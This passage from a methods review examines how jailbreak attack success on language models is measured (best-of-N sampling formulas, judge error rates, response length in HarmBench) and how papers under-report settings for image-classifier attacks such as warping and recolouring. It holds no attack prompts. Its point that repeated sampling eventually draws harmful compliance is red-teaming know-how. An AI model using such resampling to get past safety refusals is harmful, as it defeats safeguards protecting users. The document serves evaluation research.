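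GAversary was the most effective attack, but it also changed about twice as many words as BAE and used nearly twice as many queries. Its advantage could come from a better search, looser edit limits or a larger query budget.

### One attempt and many attempts

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Safety evaluations send requests that the model should refuse, and a judge, usually another program, decides whether the model complied in each response. Measured attack success depends heavily on how many responses the evaluator collects for each request.

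If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. The last case comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, in which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison that gave one attack 89% success and another 31%. The first result came from 392 responses per request and the second from one, so the gap is poor evidence that the first attack is better. They recommend comparing an attack measured over many attempts with the same number of attempts using unaltered requests.

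The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. Both assumptions fail if later attempts build on the results of earlier ones. If the model runs without randomness, repeating a request doesn't raise the chance of success, because the response is the same every time.

Variation in p between requests causes a different error. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of requests on a single attempt. Model A has p = 10% for every request, while model B always complies with one request in ten and never with the rest. After ten attempts, model A has complied at least once with 65% of requests and model B still with only 10%. Putting the average p into the formula gives 65% for both. With independent attempts, this shortcut can only overestimate success, because each further increase in p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)^k. The correct average over n requests uses each request's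 own probability:

average success = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this pattern on 159 test requests. For each request, the chance of no success fell exponentially as attempts increased. For most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had a very small chance of success per attempt.

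Those small probabilities are hard to measure. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how p is distributed across requests, using a flexible curve called a Beta distribution. One of its parameters, α, describes how many requests have p near zero. Their preferred estimate extends success measured at n attempts to a larger number N:

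success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

If the success rate is 70% at 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 88% at 1,000 attempts. If every request had the same success probability p on each attempt, the predicted rate would be almost 100%. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The fit applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced the data.

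Feng and colleagues also found that, of two attacks, the one that did worse with a single attempt did better with 15. Developers face a related problem when many users send different requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest values of p in a small test to forecast rare failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 50 unaltered requests from Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. The success rate was 100% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model that also scored the content, and about 42% in an informal manual check.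 *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. It recommends correcting success rates for the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful.

Counting responses doesn't fully equalise effort either. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one automated attack needs 256,000 forward passes per request at its default settings. Another needs only 60 responses from the target, but generating them and the attacker's own text takes about 60,000 passes, since a model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word). Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which at least lets readers compare attacks after the same number of attempts.

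### How much of the response the judge sees

Evaluators must also decide how many tokens the model generates before the judge scores the response. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, showed that this choice could change measured success by up to 30%. Earlier papers hadn't standardised the number of tokens, so their results were nearly impossible to compare.

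The effect appeared with judges that search for refusal phrases. If a model writes 40 tokens of general remarks and then declines, a judge given only the first 20 tokens finds no refusal and counts the attack as a success, while a judge given the whole response counts it as a failure. A response can also open with a refusal and then comply, so a phrase search can be wrong at any length.

Mazeika and colleagues set the response length at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to judge whether the response attempted the harmful task. They also turned off randomness in the model's output, so their benchmark measures one response per test prompt and can't estimate success over repeated sampling. Evaluators can check the effect of length by generating each response only once, then scoring it at full length and after cutting it to 50, 100 and 200 tokens. If the success rate changes much between the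 two longest versions, the responses are probably still too short to score reliably.

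## Reporting attack settings, and why papers omit them

Readers can't judge how strong an attack was without knowing its settings. Both versions of the ImageNet-UA paper give most of the settings for their non-Lp attacks, often in an appendix. A later paper that borrows an attack and refers to it by name can more easily omit the settings.

### Where three papers give their settings

The table covers the two versions of ImageNet-UA and one paper that reuses its attacks, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025). Dai and colleagues update a classifier as new attacks appear and test it with Lp noise, warping, recolouring and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA.

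| Setting | Kang and colleagues, 2019 | Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023 | Dai and colleagues, 2025, main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | Appendix | Appendix | Warp 0.05, recolouring 0.06, "medium" for ImageNet-UA |
| Iterations | Main text (200) | Appendix | 20 for warp and recolouring, "default" for ImageNet-UA |
| Step size | Main text, as a rule | Appendix | Not stated |
| Restarts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
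| Loss | Main text (cross-entropy, random target class) | Written as L, not named | Not stated |
| Starting point | Main text, for some attacks | Appendix (random) | Not stated |
| Convergence check | Appendix (50 against 200 iterations) | Main text (averaged curve) | Not stated |

The last column covers only the main text. The 2025 paper also has an appendix on attack parameters, so a setting marked "not stated" may appear in that appendix. The three papers were chosen for their connection to ImageNet-UA, so they can't show how common omission is in the field.

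Dai and colleagues' *MultiRobustBench* has a clearer gap because it omits the step size for its 20-iteration warping and recolouring attacks. A recolouring attack that starts at zero needs steps of at least 0.003 to reach a radius of 0.06 in 20 iterations. At Laidlaw and Feizi's learning rate of 0.001, it would cover only about 0.02, a third of the radius. A reader who knows only the radius and the iteration count can't tell these two attacks apart. The benchmark and the 2025 paper share a lead author, so they are weak evidence about what other groups do.

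### When a name stands in for the settings

"Full AutoAttack" adequately describes an Lp attack because the suite has no parameters to tune. The 2025 paper uses it for its main Lp results. For ImageNet-UA, the paper refers to the default evaluation settings. This is less definite because Kaufmann and colleagues published one set for ImageNet and another for CIFAR-10. Iteration counts differ between the two sets for all eight core attacks, and step sizes differ for four. The medium Snow radius is 15 in one set and 4 in the other.

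A reader can reasonably assume that tests on CIFAR-10 used the CIFAR-10 settings, and that tests on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, used the ImageNet settings. Someone testing on CIFAR-100 would have to say which settings they chose, since neither set was made for that dataset.

The name of a warping attack reveals even less, because researchers have changed both the limit and the search:

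- Xiao and colleagues rely on their smoothness penalty, with a weight τ, and search with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate how the loss curves.
- *Joint Adversarial Training* puts a hard limit on the displacements and takes sign-gradient steps from a random start. It adds up the displacements and warps the original image once, because warping an already warped image again and again would blur it.
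- *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) turns τ into a hard limit on the differences between neighbouring displacements, and looks for a single warp that works on many images.
- *SSTA* (2023) applies the warp through a mask that selects part of the image, and optimises it with AdamW.

For example, Dai and colleagues' 2025 paper uses a warp radius of 0.05, which they describe as the bound from Xiao and colleagues' original 2018 paper. In the 2018 paper, 0.05 is instead the penalty weight τ, so a reader who checked it would not learn what a radius of 0.05 permits. The bound may come from a later version of the attack, since Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used 0.05 as a warp radius in 2020.

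The recolouring radius of 0.06 does match its source, but it doesn't fully define the attack. Laidlaw and Feizi's tests of two versions showed that the colour space also matters, and other papers restrict the attack further. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) compares recolouring under its usual threat model with a version confined to selected parts of the image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the average LPIPS distance from the original image was 0.0069 for the usual version and 0.0011 for the confined one.

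A paper that reports a limit on LPIPS distance also needs to name the network that measures it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) retrains the LPIPS network to resist adversarial examples, then attacks classifiers within a distance of 0.5 under each version. Classifiers that had some resistance under the original measure were completely vulnerable under the retrained one. The paper presents the new attacks as stronger, but 0.5 on one measure may permit larger changes than 0.5 on the other, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from a better search.

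### Why settings go missing

It is easier to document what researchers do than why they do it. The table separates the two.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited defaults | A later paper refers to ImageNet-UA's defaults instead of listing them | That authors don't check the defaults they inherit |
| A name treated as a full description | A warp radius credited to a paper that sets none | That authors think the name fixes the settings |
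| No standard suite | Two benchmark papers describe the lack of one | That this leads to omission |
| Compute cost | Authors shorten evaluations to save time | That they then avoid mentioning it |
| Page limits | Nothing in these papers | The whole explanation |
| Incentive to report a high score | Nothing in these papers | The whole explanation |

The best-supported explanations for omitted settings are that researchers use inherited defaults and that they rely on an attack's name to identify its settings. Both practices save space and do little harm if the reference leads to one definite set of numbers. They cause problems when the source gives several sets or when a later implementation has changed the attack.

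*MultiRobustBench* criticises papers on robustness to several attacks for using different small sets of attacks and different strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar criticism about defences against unforeseen attacks. But the lack of a standard suite is a weak explanation for why papers omit their settings. Authors have more reason to list their settings when they can't point to a standard, and they could write "default" instead only once a benchmark existed.

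Limited compute is a better explanation for running short attacks than for not reporting them. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to many kinds of attack, warns that testing against a wide variety of strong attacks may take a lot of compute. In their smaller experiments, Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks to save time, and they said so, which lets readers take the shortcut into account.

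Page limits could explain why papers move attack settings to an appendix, but not why they omit them altogether. The 2023 ImageNet-UA paper lists the radius, norm, step size and iteration count for all its ImageNet attacks in one appendix table. Kang and colleagues released an evaluation script that logs the configuration and results of every run, so an author who used it could publish the settings with almost no extra work.

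Authors may omit attack settings because they want to report a high score, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. This explanation is plausible but would be hard to prove. If it is right, models from papers that omit settings should lose more accuracy than other models when someone else attacks them properly. Testing this would require many papers with released models. It would also help to compare defence papers with papers that propose new attacks, whose authors have the opposite incentive because they want accuracy to fall.

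### A minimum reporting table

A useful report lets someone else run the same attack and judge whether it was strong enough. This table lists the minimum such a report needs, filled in for the 2023 Elastic attack at its medium radius on ImageNet. "Code" marks an entry missing from Kaufmann and colleagues' paper, which a reader would have to look for in the software.

| Item | Entry for Elastic | Where to find it |
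|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the model | Main text |
| Transformation | Displaces every pixel, after blurring the displacements | Main text |
| Width of the blur | Not stated | Code |
| Radius and norm | 0.25, L2 | Appendix |
| Unit of the radius | Not stated | Code |
| Search method | PGD on the displacements | Main text |
| Iterations | 100 | Appendix |
| Step size | 0.003 | Appendix |
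| Scaling of the gradient | Not stated | Code |
| Loss | Not named | Code |
| Starting point | Random, distribution not stated | Appendix, then code |
| Restarts | Not stated | Code |
| Which iterate counts | Not stated | Code |
| Variation between seeds | Standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.04 points in UA2, for two models | Appendix |
| Convergence | One curve, averaged over the core attacks and all models | Main text; Elastic alone needs a new run |
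| Label check | Raters named 92.0% of images correctly | Appendix |
| Version of the code | Link to the repository, no version | Main text |

The paper reports the radius, step size and iteration count, which readers are most likely to look for. The settings it omits can matter just as much. Two people could run 100 iterations with a step of 0.003 and get different results because one used a margin loss and kept the best image, while the other used cross-entropy and kept the last.

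Readers can sometimes narrow down a missing entry by calculation. Suppose that 0.25 were the L2 norm of the whole displacement field, measured in pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so the typical displacement would be

0.25 / √50,176 ≈ 0.001 pixels

and blurring would make it smaller still. A warp that slight should have almost no effect unless the attack optimises it. But random, unoptimised Elastic warps lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 62.8%. The radius is therefore almost certainly in some other unit, though only the code can settle which.

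Code is an imperfect record too, since the example commands for the 2019 benchmark don't match the paper's settings. Kang and colleagues' instructions describe a calibration file that stores the iteration count and step size for each attack and radius. That file is a better guide to the published results than the example commands.

Software also changes after publication. Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests* lists ten entries for the 2019 code. In four of them, users question the settings or report results that don't match the published ones. One is about the step size for Snow and Fog, and another is about evaluation with a weak attack. Two more concern a Gabor attack that stopped working in a newer version of PyTorch. The titles alone don't show whether every complaint was right, but an evaluator should still record the exact versions of the attack code and its libraries.

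### Judging a paper that omits settings

A reader can start by working out what the paper implies about its settings. The year and dataset usually identify the benchmark version. The radius and iteration count give the smallest step size that could reach the edge of the permitted set, as in the recolouring example. If the paper reports several radii, they can also check whether accuracy falls as the radius grows.

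It also helps to look for the same kind of model in two places. Dai and colleagues report results for ordinary L2 adversarial training in two tables, both apparently for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Main results | Comparison of regularisers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| L2 | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| L∞ | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| Warp | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Recolouring | 44.9% | 33.7% |

The figures for unaltered images, L2 and L∞ agree to within about a point, but those for recolouring differ by 11 points. Separate training runs or a difference in the attack could explain this gap. Until a reader knows which, a difference of a few points between two defences under recolouring should be treated as only weak evidence that one is more robust.

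If the authors have released their model, the next step is to reproduce one published number before trying anything stronger:

1. Choose an accuracy for a single attack at a stated radius. An average over attacks can hide two errors that cancel out.
2. Run each plausible version of the settings on the same 500 images.
3. Rule out the versions that miss the published figure by more than sampling error allows. At 60% accuracy, 500 images give a margin of about 4 points either way.
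4. Run a longer attack with a second loss and several restarts, and record how much further accuracy falls.

If two versions both match the published figure, the ambiguity between them has little effect on that model, though it could still matter for another. The published figure may also be uncertain. In the 2023 ImageNet-UA paper, a standard ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6% in one table and 1.0% in another, and ConvNeXt-V2-huge scores 17.7% in the main table but 19.1% in the text.

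A reader with little compute should first work out which error would overturn the paper's claim. Dai and colleagues report that their fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model averages 58.85% over L2, warp, L∞ and recolouring attacks, while the best model trained on all four from the start averages 54.5%. The main Lp results come from full AutoAttack, so the more doubtful results are mostly those for warp and recolouring, which used 20 iterations. The lead of 4.35 points is an average over four attacks, so to erase it, longer warp and recolouring attacks would have to lower the fine-tuned model's accuracy by a combined 17.4 points more than the other model's. A difference that large is possible, and checking for it requires running only two attacks on two models.

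When the model isn't available and the settings can't be recovered, findings of weakness usually still hold. *MultiRobustBench* reports that all 16 of its models do worse than random guessing against the worst attack. A stronger search could only lower those accuracies, so the result holds even without the step size. The reader still has to know that the altered images keep their original labels. If the radius is also unknown, a low score may only mean that the attack changed the images too much for those labels to apply.

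A high score is much less informative when the attack settings are missing. If a paper reports 60% accuracy under "a warping attack" and gives no settings, the model withstood one particular search on 60% of the images, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Nobody should rank the model against one from another paper, even if both papers name the same attack. A comparison within the paper is somewhat safer if every model faced the same attack, but one of them may still have been harder to search. Anyone who cites the figure should write "at most 60%" and name the missing settings.
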